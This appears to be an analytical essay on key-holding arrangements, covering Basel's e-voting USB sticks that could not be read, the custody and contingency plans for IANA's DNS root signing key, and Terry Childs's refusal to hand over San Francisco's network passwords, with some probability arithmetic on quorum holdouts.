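Balthasar Glättli, a member of the national parliament, said Switzerland would have had to repeat the vote if any of the four results had been extremely close. None was, so the uncounted votes did not affect the results and nobody had to pay for a national rerun. A spokesperson for the federal government still said that the canton had violated these voters' political rights. The canton suspended online voting until the end of 2026, which created a new difficulty for the same voters. In June, Grosser Rat Basel-Stadt (2026) published a question about how people who cannot vote by post had been able to take part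 in the national vote on 14 June.

The failure did not affect the other three cantons that used the system, Graubünden, St Gallen and Thurgau. Basel's votes remained secret because nobody, including the canton, could decrypt them without the missing passwords. If Swiss Post had held a complete set of passwords, the votes could have been counted, but one organisation could also have opened the ballot box alone. Sealed paper copies of the two passwords, kept in different safes under different people's control, would have been a better precaution, since paper can burn but doesn't fail for the same reasons as a USB stick.

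### Coincidence, accident or sabotage

Bluewin's *Electronic votes probably cannot be counted in the canton of Basel-Stadt* reports that the canton first announced it had found no sign of manipulation by outsiders. The public prosecutor's office soon opened a criminal investigation. Swissinfo's *Basel e-voting glitch leaves 2,000 votes uncounted* reports the office as saying that its digital crime unit had found indications that raised an initial suspicion of electoral fraud. An initial suspicion is grounds for investigating but does not establish that anyone tampered with the sticks. The canton commissioned a separate external inquiry into the cause.

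Reversemode argued in April 2026 that the sticks had been sabotaged, because three secure sticks would not fail at the same time by chance. Many sticks of this type erase themselves after several wrong PINs, so anyone who could get hold of them could have destroyed their contents by entering wrong PINs. After that, the correct code would no longer work, which fits what Greiner described. Reversemode also suggested a motive, since the failure helped opponents of online voting.

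The first step of this argument is sound. If each stick had a 1% chance of failing before the count, the chance of all three failing independently would be one in a million. But a common cause, which may be innocent, could still explain the failures. If even 1% of stick failures came from a cause that affected all three, the chance of losing them together would be one in 10,000, a hundred times higher. The sticks had a lot in common. The chancellery's document names a single Kingston model for its PIN-protected sticks. It also requires officials to keep all the voting hardware in the city hall, though in several safes and locked rooms, and makes the head of electronic voting responsible for storing it. An official who tried the wrong list of PINs on one stick after another could have erased them all by mistake.

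Someone who thought sabotage of a given ballot also had a one in 10,000 chance would have to consider the two explanations equally likely, based on the joint failure alone. Telling them apart requires evidence about how the sticks failed. Dead electronics would suggest a defect or damage, and an empty memory would suggest deletion. A stick that had reset itself after too many wrong codes would show that somebody had entered them, but not why. The canton's rules also require two people to record every removal from a safe, so investigators should have a list of who handled the equipment, and any gap in it would also be informative.

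The Swiss Federal Chancellery's risk assessment for online voting (Bundeskanzlei, 2026) had already listed the loss of cast votes as a risk, with deliberate destruction of the means of decryption as one possible cause. When the Chancellery updated the assessment after the Basel failure, it did not include this risk among the five that need special monitoring, and it concluded that the overall situation had not changed significantly since January.

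### Proving that a key is gone

Investigators in Basel had three objects to examine, but when a keyholder reports losing a file, there may be nothing to examine. A keyholder can easily prove possession of a private key, for instance by decrypting a test message, but no test can prove that someone doesn't have one. A trustee will fail the test in the same way whether they have deleted the key, forgotten where it is or hidden it. Anyone could confirm from the public Helios page that a share was missing from the IACR election, but not why it was missing.

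The timing of a reported key loss can help show whether it was deliberate, because a keyholder who wants to block an unwelcome result must first know or guess what it is. In an n-of-n election, if the other trustees' contributions are already visible, the last trustee can privately add the missing one, read the total and only then decide whether to report a lost key. The IACR described its case as an honest mistake, and the published accounts contain no evidence against that. But a system that gives the last trustee this option makes even an honest loss look suspicious. Under a 2-of-3 threshold, the first two contributions settle the result, so the third trustee cannot withhold it.

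Regular tests of possession, such as the rehearsals by the domain name system's keyholders, would also help. They narrow down when a key could have been lost, though they can't show whether the loss was deliberate. If a trustee passes a test on Monday and reports the key missing on Tuesday, just after a dispute, the others have reason to ask questions. Tests also let an honest keyholder discover and report a loss before the key is needed. If Basel had tested its sticks when voting opened, and found them unreadable then, it would have had more time to send out paper ballots.

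Often the other keyholders can't establish why a key is missing, so they need a response that does not depend on knowing the motive. Replacing a trustee who cannot produce a key, as happened when Yung resigned, makes sense whether the cause is carelessness or a disguised refusal. It also means that someone who falsely reports a lost key can block only one decision before losing the position. Someone who objects on principle can refuse openly instead, which gives the others a reason they can dispute. For the current decision to go ahead, there must be enough working shares without the missing one. The IACR used a 3-of-3 scheme, so replacing the trustee helped only with the next election, and the votes in the first could not be decrypted.

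## The root key of the domain name system: when keyholders cannot attend

The IACR could rerun its election a month later, but the operator of the internet's root key cannot postpone its work for long, because the signatures it makes with the key expire on fixed dates and computers all over the world depend on them. In 2020 and 2021 the operator lost access in turn to a safe, its keyholders and one share of its backup. It still met every deadline, largely because its own staff can physically reach nearly everything the keyholders are there to control.

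### Signatures with an expiry date

The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses of computers. Lookups start from the root zone, a file that lists the servers responsible for .org, .com and every other top-level domain. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures so that resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, can reject forged answers. Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone, signs it with a zone signing key. The root key, officially the key signing key, signs only the list of public keys that resolvers should accept for the root zone. That list includes Verisign's public key. Resolvers accept the root key's signature because they already have a copy of the key's public half, known as a trust anchor.

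Verisign changes its own key every three months, and resolvers do not accept the new one until it has been signed with the root key. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) links this schedule to the key ceremonies, the quarterly meetings where staff and keyholders use the root key. Changing the root key itself is much harder because every resolver that checks signatures must update its trust anchor.

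IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) caps each signature's validity at 21 days, so each ceremony produces a series of signatures to cover the coming quarter. The short validity limits the damage if someone steals Verisign's key, because the signature authenticating it soon expires. It also sets the deadline for new signatures, because if the last one expires without a replacement, resolvers that check signatures will reject every answer that depends on the root.

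### What the keyholders hold

IANA, the ICANN team that operates the root key, keeps it in four hardware security modules, two in El Segundo, California, and two in Culpeper, Virginia. Each site has seven volunteer keyholders, called cryptographic officers, and at least three of them are needed to activate the modules there. Officers from one site cannot stand in for those at the other. The policy bars anyone affiliated with ICANN or Verisign from the role.

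Each officer carries a metal key to a deposit box in a safe at their site. The box contains the smart card that activates a module, and the officer holds neither the card nor a share of the root key. Eklund-Löwinder (2020), in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, a mailing-list discussion, explained as a serving officer that the box opens only with a second key, which belongs to the ceremony administrator, and that the card's PIN is not secret. IANA's policy sets it to 11223344 for every card. The modules are in another safe, which a different person controls. The officers therefore cannot obtain the root key by meeting somewhere else. The operator, however, has the modules, cards and boxes in one building.

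The backup is arranged the opposite way. Each site also stores an encrypted copy of the root key, and IANA has divided the key that decrypts it among seven other volunteers, the recovery shareholders, who keep their shares away from the sites, typically in a bank. An attacker would have to steal the backup from a site and also corrupt enough shareholders to decrypt it.

The recovery threshold of four that Crocker questioned came from a talk that Kim Davies, who runs IANA, gave at the 2021 ICANN workshop. The October 2025 policy sets the threshold at five. Its change log goes back to 2018 and lists no change to the threshold, so Davies probably misspoke.

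### Twenty hours of drilling

On 11 February 2020, the day before the fortieth ceremony, staff at El Segundo began replacing the locks on both safes because the manufacturer was retiring the old model. The first replacement went smoothly. The lock on the second safe, which held the signing equipment, indicated that the combination was correct, but the bolt did not move.

Nobody could see inside the safe, so staff had to guess at the cause. Davies (2020), in *Root KSK Management in 2020*, recalled wondering whether the person responsible for the combination had forgotten it or misdialled it, which had happened before. Repeated attempts took time because locks of this kind impose longer and longer waits after errors. A clumsy repair could also set off the safe's defences.

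The next day, IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) announced the fault and named Culpeper as a possible alternative. The manufacturer's remedy was to drill out the lock. This was supposed to take a few hours but took about 20 over two days, partly because the drilling triggered the lock's protection against break-ins. According to The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed*, staff took shifts to keep the facility secure. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 40* (2020) records that the ceremony began at 5 p.m. on Saturday 15 February, three days late but more than six weeks before anyone needed the new signatures.

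Officers normally set aside only two days, one for the ceremony and one in reserve. One officer writes in APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020) that three agreed to stay longer, exactly the number required. If one of the three had flown home, IANA would have had to bring officers back later or rearrange the next ceremony in Virginia.

Drilling the broken lock did not bypass the quorum, because three officers still had to open their boxes in the other safe before anyone could use the modules. Drilling would also be a poor way to steal in secret, since it took 20 hours and destroyed the lock.

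### Four keys by courier

Two months later the equipment worked, but the pandemic kept the officers from travelling. ICANN had spread them around the world to make collusion difficult, which left them exposed to this kind of common-cause failure. Moonesamy (2020), one of the officers, wrote that several countries had suspended international flights, including the one where Moonesamy lived. Davies (2020) reported that other participants withdrew for personal reasons or because of company rules.

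The next ceremony had to produce signatures for July. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020), a board resolution, set out four options, with a condition for moving from each to the next:

- **Option A** was to meet in Culpeper on 23 April as planned, with at least three officers present.
- **Option B** was to use only officers living in the United States. Culpeper had exactly three, and one could not attend on 23 April, so the date would have to change and nobody could fall ill.
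- **Option C** was for staff to hold the ceremony at El Segundo without the officers in the room. It would become the preferred option if ICANN's president could not be confident of holding the ceremony under option B by 8 May.
- **Option D** was to stop signing the root zone and ask the operators of resolvers everywhere to switch off checking. The board would decide on this if there had been no ceremony by 19 June.

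ICANN's *Minutes* (2020) show that when the board met on 16 April, Davies already expected to use option C. All the directors present voted for the plans.

Staff still needed at least three smart cards from the locked boxes. Four of the seven El Segundo officers sent their box keys to Los Angeles, one more than staff needed. The alternative was to drill the boxes, as IANA had already done with those of two officers who resigned. Each officer wrapped the key in opaque material, presumably so that nobody could photograph and copy it, and sealed it in a tamper-evident bag. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains that different members of staff kept the keys separately. Staff opened the bags on camera during the ceremony so that the officers could check their keys, and afterwards arranged separately for couriers to return them.

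Seven people were in the room on 23 April. The officers watched online and could interrupt through a private video conference. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020) lists signatures for three quarters, up to March 2021, and offers the script, logs and camera footage for download.

Signing nine months ahead meant that nobody had to meet again that year. Staff received finished signatures for particular Verisign keys and could not use them to sign anything else. ICANN kept the later batches and released them a quarter at a time, so it could have withheld the matching signatures if one of those Verisign keys had leaked. But the officers gave up two chances to refuse to take part, because two ordinary ceremonies were no longer necessary.

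People other than the officers could also have stopped the work. The company that provides the buildings might have closed them, and local authorities had ordered people to stay at home. ICANN had to get a waiver to enter its own facility. The 3-of-7 formula covers only the officers, although a landlord or a health department could have blocked all seven of them at once.

### After the cameras are off

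Davies had described the plan to DNS operators on 26 March, four weeks before the ceremony, when drilling the boxes was still a possibility. Myasoedov (2020) objected that using the credentials without the officers present "will shatter confidence" in the system of community representatives. When Davies (2020) asked what the danger was, Myasoedov answered that there was no specific concern. Staff could perform any operation without the officers, so in Myasoedov's view only the officers' presence created confidence.

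Davies (2020) hoped that trust in the root key did not depend critically on the officers. Trust, like physical security, should rest on several overlapping protections. Anyone could watch the ceremonies, an outside firm audited them every year, and IANA published the software, logs and footage. If people believed that the officers were critical to trust, Davies wrote, IANA had either explained the other protections badly or needed to do more.

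Kumari (2020), a former backup representative, pointed out that even if staff drilled the boxes, broadcast a flawless ceremony and fitted new locks, they would then have a "big pile-o-keys" to those locks. They could put numbered seals over the locks, but security would then depend on stickers signed by the same people who had the keys. Kisteleki (2020) did not doubt the staff's honesty but agreed that nobody could prove their good conduct after the ceremony. Lansing (2020) preferred to avoid drilling a safe, mainly because of the impression it makes on people, but conceded that it might be the most practical choice.

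Sending the keys by courier met part of Kumari's objection, because the old locks stayed in place and the keys were later returned to the officers. An officer who opposed the plan could also refuse to send a key, and four agreed, which is more than an ordinary ceremony requires. But the officers did not control the keys while they were in Los Angeles. Any three of the four people looking after them could have supplied enough keys for a ceremony, if the ceremony administrator and those in charge of the safes had joined in. All of these people worked for the same organisation, so their employer might have been able to pressure them all.

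The board acknowledged that option C could weaken trust but accepted that risk because the alternatives were worse. Stopping the signatures in an orderly way would have required resolver operators around the world to act at short notice. It would probably have caused widespread outages and might have permanently ruined DNSSEC's reputation. Letting the signatures expire would have caused failures from July. A supervised ceremony with borrowed keys was therefore a sensible compromise.

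### The search for Dan Kaminsky's share

Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher whose discoveries helped persuade the internet community to adopt DNSSEC, became a recovery shareholder at the first ceremony in 2010. He died in April 2021, and IANA had no emergency contact for him. After a few weeks, staff found members of his extended family through press interviews the relatives had given, and the family's lawyer eventually put staff in touch with his parents.

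His parents knew about his role but not where he kept the share, because the role required him to keep the location secret. It was not among his belongings at home in San Francisco. The family worked out that it was probably in a bank deposit box in New York, but did not at first know which bank. Settling the estate took many months. His parents then flew to New York just to have the box drilled, and brought the contents back to San Francisco, where Davies collected them. The share was still in the sealed bag from 2010.

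IANA could have opened the backup without the seventh share, as six remained. Davies described the position as "a quorum of four of six", but the policy's threshold was five, so only one more shareholder could be missing. If each shareholder has the invented 5% chance of being unavailable, losing one of the seven shares raises the chance of lockout from 0.38% to 3.3%. With a threshold of four, it would have risen from 0.019% to 0.22%. During the pandemic the real risk was surely higher, because most of the shareholders lived abroad.

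The usual remedy for a lost share is to issue a new set. Davies said this required all seven shareholders to attend, which is more than an emergency recovery would need. Without the travel restrictions, IANA might have given up the search after a month or two and called everyone together.

Recovering the share also made the encrypted backup less secure for a while. ICANN kept the share in a secure room at its office, so it held both the backup and one of the seven shares, and would have needed four accomplices instead of five to read the backup. According to slides by Filip, an officer who joined at the same time, IANA filled Kaminsky's place at a ceremony in May 2022.

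The policy requires recovery shareholders to prove every year that they still have their shares. In 2021, Davies described the practice as asking each of them to confirm that the share was safe. Kaminsky had always done so. But a yearly confirmation doesn't ensure that others can find a share after its holder dies, or that the smart card still works. Nobody had tested the cards since 2010, and Davies suggested doing so every five to ten years. Crocker proposed that shareholders write down where they keep their shares, which would save months of searching, and encrypt the note so that several people must cooperate to read it.

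### From waiting to a new key

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025), version 3.8, covers what to do if staff cannot sign in time, if someone steals the root key, or if all the modules fail. A problem that staff can fix before the signatures expire does not count as a disruption, so the jammed safe would not have counted as one.

If the officers cannot attend but at least one site is open, staff first inform them and look for a later date before the signatures expire. If there is no such date but there is enough time, staff may collect the box keys by courier, using sealed packaging and signed statements to document who had them. If they cannot get the keys, staff drill the boxes open on film and use the cards. Once enough officers can travel, IANA holds an extra ceremony and gives them new box keys.

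If neither site is accessible, staff create a temporary root key in another module elsewhere, sign with it and publish its public half. They do the same if the modules have failed and the recovery shareholders are unavailable. If the shareholders, a working site and a usable backup are all available, staff can rebuild the original key instead. After a theft, they destroy the old key if possible and make a new one.

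A new key lets IANA produce signatures, but resolvers will not yet trust them. APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) quotes the standard for automatic updates, which requires resolvers to wait at least 30 days before accepting a new key. During that time the new key must be signed with the old one, as slides from NOG.FI, a Finnish network operators' meeting, explain. If the old key is out of reach, only signatures already made with it can be used, and operators have to install the new trust anchor themselves or get it through a software update. Replacing the key is therefore slow in an emergency, but it is also hard to abuse, because nobody can secretly make the world's resolvers accept a key they have generated.

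A further branch dates from April 2020. If staff expect a long interruption, they can ask to sign more quarters at the next ceremony.

| Step | Officers who must cooperate | Other conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait for a new date | 3, in person | Current signatures must last long enough |
| Collect box keys by courier | 3, from a distance | Documented chain of custody |
| Drill the boxes | None | Officers informed, filming, signed statements |
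| Sign further ahead | Depends on how staff activate the module | Consent of IANA and Verisign, and approval by their executives |
| Create a temporary key | None | Resolvers must adopt the new trust anchor |

### What stops the operator

Drilling open the officers' boxes is the weakest path in the table. Guards, safes and cameras still protect the root key from outsiders, but the operator can use it without any of the seven officers, instead of needing three. The written procedure specifies who must approve the extra signatures when signing ahead, but not who must approve drilling. The board's resolution does refer to "proper authorization by management" for the emergency options, but that still leaves the decision with the operator.

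IANA can also change the rules. Davies acknowledged that its facilities had always allowed ceremonies without the minimum number of officers, but that IANA had not clearly defined when to hold one. An internal ICANN committee revised the procedures on 6 April 2020, 17 days before staff used them. The revision also made an exception to the rule that no signature may expire more than 180 days ahead. Without that exception, signing in advance for the period until March 2021 would have broken the policy. ICANN consulted the officers, the auditor and several mailing lists, but did not have to invite formal public comments. People had four weeks to object, but they could not veto the outcome.

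A false emergency would still be hard to stage. Anyone can look up when the current signatures expire, so IANA cannot invent a deadline. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* names all the officers, and any of them could publicly contradict a claim that they were unavailable. The procedure also requires staff to inform the officers first.

IANA relies on tamper evidence to reveal a secret break-in. Davies writes in his slides that "undetected access is what we are primarily designing against", and that staff can replace the root key if they detect an intrusion. Intruders who drilled three boxes would leave damaged locks, and anyone who disturbed the equipment would have to get around numbered, signed bags and camera recordings. An annual audit provides another check, and IANA (2026) reports that the one for the year to November 2025 was the sixteenth in a row without an exception.

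This protection works only if someone independent checks for tampering. Ceremonies normally alternate between the sites, so each site goes about six months without one, and an officer who misses a ceremony may not see their own box for a year. A staff member who could both replace a seal and alter the records could defeat much of the system. IANA reduces that risk by publishing the records and dividing the roles, so an insider would need help from several colleagues and would have to deceive outsiders who kept copies of the records.

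Tamper evidence also needs a remedy for the theft it reveals. Once resolvers reject a stolen signing key, the thief's copy is useless, but there is no remedy for stolen model weights.

### A backup in the same safe

At the 2021 workshop, Davies doubted whether the recovery shareholders would be needed in any realistic disaster. IANA keeps the encrypted backups in the same safes as the modules, so a fire that destroyed the modules would probably destroy the backups too. If a fire struck only one site, the other site's modules would still work. The backups help only if something disables all four modules but leaves the backups intact. A faulty software update might do that to modules whose backups are on smart cards. But IANA now also uses modules made by Thales, for which the backup is another Thales device, so even this case is less convincing.

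Dividing the decryption key among seven people protects the backup from thieves but not from fire. Davies considered storing the backups elsewhere or building a third site. He had pointed out in Kühne's *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity* that more sites would cost money, give attackers more places to try, and leave each site unused for longer between ceremonies. IANA had once suggested adding redundancy to the officers' arrangements, but the officers opposed it.

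In October 2025 the policy still required three of seven officers and five of seven recovery shares, and required the backups to be kept in the equipment safe. However, eleven of the fourteen current officers had taken up their posts in 2022 or later, and two more recovery shareholders had handed over in 2024. IANA can fill vacancies from twelve backup representatives, eleven of them appointed since 2023.

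More importantly, IANA published the latest replacement key long before it needed it. Davies had raised the idea of a standby key in 2020. IANA generated a new root key in 2023, abandoned it when the manufacturer discontinued the module, and made another in 2024. Mitchell, IANA's technical director, announced that this key would spend nearly two years in the root zone before its first use, so that IANA could switch to it sooner in an emergency. According to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, resolvers with automatic updates should have trusted the key from 10 February 2025. If the old key had been stolen after that date, IANA could have switched to the new one without waiting another 30 days.

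It was only a partial standby. The policy requires IANA to distribute a new key to every active site before putting it into service, so a disaster that closed both sites would have made both keys inaccessible. Davies had warned that a standby key should be stored elsewhere, and had asked how a smaller facility could protect it well enough.

IANA switched to the new key on 11 October 2026. *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry JPRS, reports that the change went as planned, although ICANN was examining reports of problems on some systems. The old key is due to be revoked on 11 January 2027. After that, resolvers will again have only one trusted root key until IANA publishes another.

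## A keyholder who refuses: San Francisco's city network in 2008

IANA could always reach the root key because its staff controlled the buildings, the safes and the modules. San Francisco's city government owned its network and could enter the rooms that housed it, but for twelve days in July 2008 it could not change the network's settings. Terry Childs, the engineer who ran the network, was the only person who knew the passwords, and he refused to share them. He had also set up the equipment so that anyone who tried to get in without him would wipe it.

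### How one engineer came to hold every password

Childs joined the city's technology department in 2003 and from 2005 built FiberWAN, a fibre-optic network that came to serve more than 65 city departments. The state appeal court's opinion, *The People v. Terry Childs* (published on FindLaw), describes how he gained sole control of the network. At first he and his assistant, Glacier Ybanez, both used the password. When Ybanez returned from another assignment in spring 2007, the password had changed, and Childs refused to tell him the new one in case he passed it on to managers. Ybanez replied that he would give it to them if they asked, because the codes did not belong to him.

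Their manager, Herbert Tong, knew that the network now depended on Childs alone, but he wanted it finished and feared that a confrontation would slow the work. When Childs took extended leave, he gave Tong a sealed envelope that he said contained the passwords. Tong didn't need to open it, and when Childs came back, Tong returned it still sealed to prove that he hadn't used them. A sealed envelope is an inexpensive way to provide emergency access and show whether anyone has used it, but Tong gave this one back to Childs, who already knew the passwords.

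Tong was also counting on a password recovery feature, which lets an engineer standing at a device restart it and set a new password. Childs blocked this in stages. He disabled the feature on the devices in departments' offices. He could not disable it on the network's core routers, so he erased their configurations, the instructions for directing traffic, from permanent memory. The only working copies were then in memory that is erased when the power is cut. On 8 July 2008 he also disabled the ports through which an engineer could log in directly.

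By then he had refused Tong's direct instructions to share access with Ybanez and to hand over the passwords. When staff heard in May about possible layoffs, he told a colleague, "I have the keys to the kingdom." He later said he had been joking about his superior skills.

### Twelve days without control

On 9 July the department's chief operating officer, Richard Robinson, told Childs that he was being reassigned and asked for the passwords. A human resources representative was in the room, and a police inspector joined later. Tong, other staff and people from Cisco, the equipment's manufacturer, listened on a speakerphone to test whatever Childs gave them. Childs first said he no longer had access, then supplied passwords that did not work. He also denied having a backup of the configurations, although he had one in his backpack with his laptop. The city suspended him, and police arrested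 him on 12 July. His bail was $5 million.

The network never stopped working. The San Francisco Chronicle's first report, *S.F. officials locked out of computer network* (Van Derbeken, 2008), cited authorities who accused Childs of having virtually commandeered it, but a router needs no password to forward traffic, because it follows the configuration it already holds. People need the password only to inspect or change that configuration. Computerworld's *Sorting out the facts in the Terry Childs case* found that the city had lost no data or applications, and the appeal court also recorded no outages. Without the password, however, the city's engineers could not diagnose faults, repair or update the network, or appoint a new administrator, and they had to postpone connecting two more departments.

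This gave the city time, but only until something broke or had to change. The data centre was due to lose power for maintenance on 19 July, which could have wiped the configuration there, so the city postponed the work. Unplanned failures were also a risk. A power failure had erased one agency's configuration in December 2007, and a fire had cut the power to two core routers in March 2008. Childs was available to restore the agency's connection after the first failure, but he would not have helped in July. Two failures in about seven months are a weak basis for an estimate, but at that rate the chance of another would be about 11% over twelve days and more than half over three months.

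By 17 July the engineers had concluded that gentle methods would not work soon and began to take more risks with the service. Childs then offered the passwords to Mayor Gavin Newsom alone. According to CIO, Newsom visited him in jail on 21 July and got the passwords within 15 minutes. IT World Canada's *San Francisco Mayor convinces Terry Childs to hand over the network passwords* reports that the mayor had not told the technology department about the visit. The passwords did not work until Childs explained how to log in through a particular device. Two days later, according to *Parts of San Francisco network still locked out* (2008), administrators still could not get into the city's internet phone system or the local networks of two departments.

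The city paid consultants $646,000 and used staff time worth $220,000. An expert testified that rebuilding the configurations would have cost $300,000, less than the $379,861 the city spent trying to regain access during the twelve days. The city presumably paid more to avoid the long interruption that rebuilding would have caused.

### Hostage-taker or custodian

Prosecutors argued that Childs wanted to make himself impossible to dismiss. IT World Canada quotes prosecutor Conrad Del Rosario summarizing the threat as "You suspend me; the FiberWAN goes down." Childs had a motive, because he had concealed felony convictions when he applied for the job and could not pass the background check for work on the police network. He had also applied to copyright the city's configurations as his own, and the application made the locations of some network devices public through the Library of Congress.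 Childs testified that he did not know the documents would be public, but the filing is hard to reconcile with a concern for security.

Childs said he was protecting the network from careless and unqualified managers. Three experts testified that it was unwise to give an administrator's password over a speakerphone, and a defence expert said that managers do not generally need such access. *Terry Childs*, a set of ethics notes from Loyola University Chicago, adds that Childs could not know who was listening, that the department had no clear lines of authority and that the city had let him hold the passwords alone for almost two years. He asked for no money, and he finally chose to give the passwords to the elected official responsible for the whole department.

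The speakerphone was a good reason not to reveal the passwords at that meeting, but it does not justify giving false ones or hiding the backup. The Loyola notes concede that Childs could have asked which technical person should receive the passwords. In IT World Canada's *Interview with Terry Childs juror*, the juror Jason Chilton, a network engineer, said Childs could have created an account for someone else and let that person remove his access. Both readings may be partly true, since Childs may have sincerely believed that nobody else was competent and also had reason to find that belief convenient.

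### The verdict and the appeal

A judge dismissed three charges about modems that Childs had connected to the network. In April 2010 a jury convicted him on the remaining charge, knowingly and without permission denying computer services to an authorised user. Chilton said the jurors easily agreed that the ability to administer the routers was a service and that Childs had denied it. They spent most of their time on whether Robinson was an "authorized user", because the city had no formal policy on who was. An email from late June helped settle the question. In it, Childs had sent his manager user names and passwords for some of the equipment and copied in Robinson.

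Chilton also blamed the city, telling ABC7 News that Childs's supervisors "did everything wrong that they possibly could". In August 2010 the judge sentenced Childs to four years in prison, two of them because the losses exceeded $200,000. With credit for the time he had already spent in jail, he was free by May 2011. The court also ordered him to pay the city $1,485,791, about $1.1 million of it for securing and checking the network after he handed over the passwords.

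Childs appealed, arguing that the law was meant for hackers, not employees. The appeal court rejected this argument in October 2013. It reasoned that several offenses in the statute require unauthorized access but this one does not, so it can apply to someone who uses lawful access to lock others out. The court also found that Childs could not have believed he had permission to refuse, since he had already lost the role and his employer owned the information.

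A quorum keyholder whose contract includes a right to refuse has a defence that Childs lacked, at least under a law like California's, which applies to acts done "without permission". The contract should also name the people who may make a request, so that nobody has to work it out from old emails.

### What a veto is worth

San Francisco had a 1-of-1 scheme, so Childs could block access alone. Under a 5-of-7 scheme, three keyholders would have to refuse together, though each lost share reduces that number by one.

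| Working shares | Refusals needed to block | Can the rest issue new shares if one keyholder refuses? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 3 | Yes |
| 6 | 2 | Yes |
| 5 | 1 | No |
| 4 | None, as access is already lost | No |

Suppose two shares are lost, a lockout costs the owner $1 million a day, and a court would need 20 days to make a keyholder cooperate. Any of the five remaining keyholders could demand almost $20 million, because paying would be cheaper than waiting. An even split of the saving would give the holdout $10 million for a single approval. The other four have the same power, so paying one encourages the rest to hold out too. If each asks for $5 million, the total is $25 million, and the owner is better off waiting for the court. The owner then loses $20 million and the keyholders are paid nothing.

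One spare keyholder greatly reduces how much any keyholder can demand. If six shares work and only five are needed, the owner can leave out whoever asks for the most, so even if all six want money, each has a reason to ask for less than the others. Two of them could still block access by agreeing to refuse together, but the owner can break that agreement by offering either one a modest sum. The price stays high only if each trusts the other to turn down such an offer.

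The owner therefore has to replace a lost share before a dispute starts. Making a new set takes five working shares, so once only five remain, the holdout can also veto the replacement. Suppose each keyholder has a 3% chance of losing a share in a year. If nobody replaces lost shares, after five years there is a 20% chance that exactly two are gone, which gives every remaining keyholder a veto, and a further 6% chance that three or more are gone, which makes access impossible. If the owner replaces every lost share within a month, the chance that exactly two are missing at any given moment is about 0.013%.

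Extra keyholders help when absences are temporary. If each keyholder is unavailable 5% of the time, as assumed earlier, a 5-of-7 scheme has exactly the five it needs 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.06% for a 5-of-9 scheme. The two extra keyholders also make theft about six times as likely, though the chance is still small, at 1 in 2.7 million.

### Refusing on principle, for gain or under pressure

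Childs never named a sum, but Triano Williams, a system administrator at the American College of Education, did. The online college in Indianapolis dismissed him in April 2016 and then found that it could not get into the Google account that held its email. According to Campus Technology's *College Lays Off Sys Admin and Loses Access to Google* (2017), Williams was the only employee with the login details, and he asked for $200,000 for his consulting time, which the college called blackmail.

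Williams said he had left the password saved on his work laptop and returned it. The college accused him of wiping the laptop first, while he said the college must have wiped it (Sophos News, 2017). If the college wiped it, it had locked itself out and was asking a former employee to work for nothing, but if Williams did, he was holding the college to ransom. *Court Rules Against Former IT Administrator* (Turley, 2017) reports that the court sided with the college. A demand for money is good evidence that a keyholder is refusing for gain, but former keyholders can also send honest bills. An owner can avoid some of this confusion by agreeing in advance what a departing keyholder must hand over and how much they will be paid for the work.

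Capture is harder to recognise, because a keyholder threatened or bribed by a competitor need not ask the owner for anything. If a government has ordered the refusal, replacing the keyholder may not help, because the government can give the successor the same order.

### Reasons and deadlines

An owner could require any keyholder who refuses access to give a written reason at the time. This would have helped in San Francisco, where Childs cited his copyright in February 2008, said in July that managers were unqualified, and stressed security at his trial. A written record makes changes in explanation easier to spot and lets others check each claim, as the jury did with the June email.

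Asking what would change the keyholder's mind is even more useful. Someone acting on principle can often name a condition, such as an independent audit or a different recipient. Childs wanted a visit from the mayor, which took 15 minutes. If the city had asked for his condition on 9 July, it might have saved twelve days. Someone who refuses for gain must either admit what they want or invent another condition, which the owner may be able to meet. A captured keyholder can keep inventing conditions, so the pattern emerges only slowly from the record. Some honest keyholders will have only a suspicion, or a reason they cannot safely disclose, so a poor explanation should prompt an inquiry and never count as the keyholder's approval.

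A deadline for replying helps distinguish a keyholder who refuses from one who is absent. Some cryptocurrency wallets also require fewer approvals when a keyholder stays silent. But if an open refusal also expired after a month, an owner could defeat any objection by waiting. It is safer for the dispute to go to an independent adjudicator when the deadline passes. In the earlier example, a ruling within five days would reduce the most a holdout could demand from $20 million to $5 million.

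### Removal without destroying the veto

If the other keyholders judge a refusal and can remove the person who refused, the owner must accept either weaker protection against theft or a removal rule that fails when it is most needed. Suppose a hardware module holds the whole key and requires five approvals out of seven. If four keyholders can remove a fifth and appoint an ally, the scheme is effectively 4-of-7, and theft becomes about 80 times more likely at the rates used earlier. If removal takes five votes, theft gets no easier, but when two keyholders are missing and one refuses, only four are left to vote for removal.

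An outside adjudicator is one compromise, and Childs's own trial provides an example. A California criminal jury must be unanimous, so each of the twelve jurors can block a verdict. According to the opinion on FindLaw, one juror wrote to the judge that the other eleven wanted to convict and that he felt pressured to agree. He also insisted on a longer lunch break and warned that without it he would be too angry to keep an open mind. The judge removed him for disclosing the deliberations and threatening not to be impartial. An alternate replaced him, and the jury restarted deliberations and convicted Childs that afternoon.

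Childs argued that the court had removed the juror for doubting the evidence, which the law forbids. The appeal court disagreed, applying a rule that the misconduct must appear in the record as "a demonstrable reality". The other eleven jurors could not remove him themselves or choose his replacement. The case is still uncomfortable because removing the only known dissenter led directly to a verdict. California lets a judge remove a juror for misconduct even when the misconduct may be connected to the juror's view of the case. Federal courts have a stricter rule, which would suit keyholders better when a wrong approval cannot be undone.

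A rule could let four keyholders replace a fifth only if an adjudicator finds misconduct, such as demanding money or lying about a share. If the adjudicator has the same 2% chance of being corrupt as a keyholder, this rule raises the chance of theft from 1 in 15 million to about 1 in 6 million. If four corrupt keyholders could deceive the adjudicator one time in five, the chance would be about 1 in 900,000. That is a large increase in risk to deal with one holdout, and adding spare keyholders is usually better. If the key itself is divided, someone would also have to hold a spare share and release it only after the ruling.

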